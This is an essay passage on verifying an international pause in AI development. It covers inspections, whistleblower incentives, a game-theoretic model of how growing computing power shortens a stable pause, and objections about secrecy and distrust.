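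Scher also considers people as a source of evidence. Inspectors could interview researchers or work full time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Whistleblowers could receive rewards, and their families could receive asylum. Such offers would matter more in China, where a whistleblower could not count on a free press or independent courts, but the lack of those protections would also deter more people from coming forward. Automation could weaken this evidence in both countries, since a secret project that relies on AI systems to do research needs fewer people who might talk.

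### How growing computing power erodes an agreement

Even good inspections may become inadequate over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause the development of more capable AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. One starts six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. The visible gap stays the same throughout the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could close that gap, because its computing power keeps growing.

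Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival does not answer in time, and 1.0 for an open race. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the result is an open race. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to make cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The table shows how quickly inspectors must work to achieve that chance.

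| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection time that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Faster detection costs more, and in the example neither country will pay to detect cheating in less than 18 months on average. The pause therefore stops being worthwhile for both countries after 18.9 months, even though neither has cheated. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, which makes cooperating more valuable, the pause can last 25.5 months.

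Gan chose most of these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also treats even a temporary lead as decisive. With the same inputs, a leader that ignored the cheating for the whole 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. If reaching that level first were all that mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating, and the agreement could last longer.

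The argument for why time runs out is more reliable than the dates, and it complicates chip policy. A follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Keeping chips from China could therefore give inspectors more time, but it also makes Beijing harder to reassure.

### What still depends on trust

Gan's standard of deterrence would not satisfy an observer who fears disaster. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut its chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to find violations about six times as fast, which would cost more than three times what either country is willing to pay. The observer must either accept the risk or believe that the rival does not want to cheat.

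Either side can also leave an agreement openly. Inspections give warning only if a government has to do something visible before it can gain from leaving, and a country that legally accumulated chips during a pause could start using them the day after it leaves. A notice period helps only if the departing government respects it. Inspectors can report where the chips are and how they are being used now, but each government still has to forecast what its rival will want later.

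Responding to a violation requires a different kind of trust, which is trust in the accuser. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, Washington might accuse Beijing on the basis of intelligence it refused to share, and Beijing might call the accusation a pretext for restarting. People who already distrust Washington would probably believe Beijing.

### Objections to inspection and restraint

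Inspections can expose secrets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten security. An inspector who learns how a data centre works may also learn how to attack it or copy its models.

Engineers are working on methods that reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides trust. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could read a company's code and report only violations, though both governments would first have to trust the reviewer. These methods answer the objection well in the long run, but the checks that are ready now tend to need the most access, so an agreement signed soon would expose more than a later one.

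A rival might also exploit reassurance. If Washington showed that it would make concessions to gain Beijing's confidence, Beijing could claim to remain afraid and ask for more. Patell and Guest recognise this danger and would limit American commitments to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. They add that restraint can also serve a country's own interests. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of maximising its chance of winning a war, because it wanted to avoid one. This reply is persuasive for promises not to attack first, which leave American defences intact, but less so for a weapon that an enemy could keep locked through deception.

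The hardest objection to answer is that distrust may keep inspectors out. A government that regards its rival as hostile will suspect the rival's inspectors of spying, and the rival will take its refusal to admit them as proof that it has something to hide. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will from the start. The 1987 missile treaty showed that inspections are possible even when one side is autocratic and the prior on its trustworthiness is low. But its inspectors examined missiles that both sides had agreed to destroy, whereas AI inspectors would visit data centres that both countries want to keep using.

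Governments can begin with checks that need little permission. They can use satellites to look for large data centres without the other side's consent, and each country could test location checks on its own chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using export controls to test methods that could later support an international agreement. That would give engineers practice, but Beijing might be reluctant to accept devices that Washington had first used to keep chips out of China. A joint trial at one data centre in each country, using equipment that both sides had taken apart and examined, would avoid that association and put few secrets at risk.
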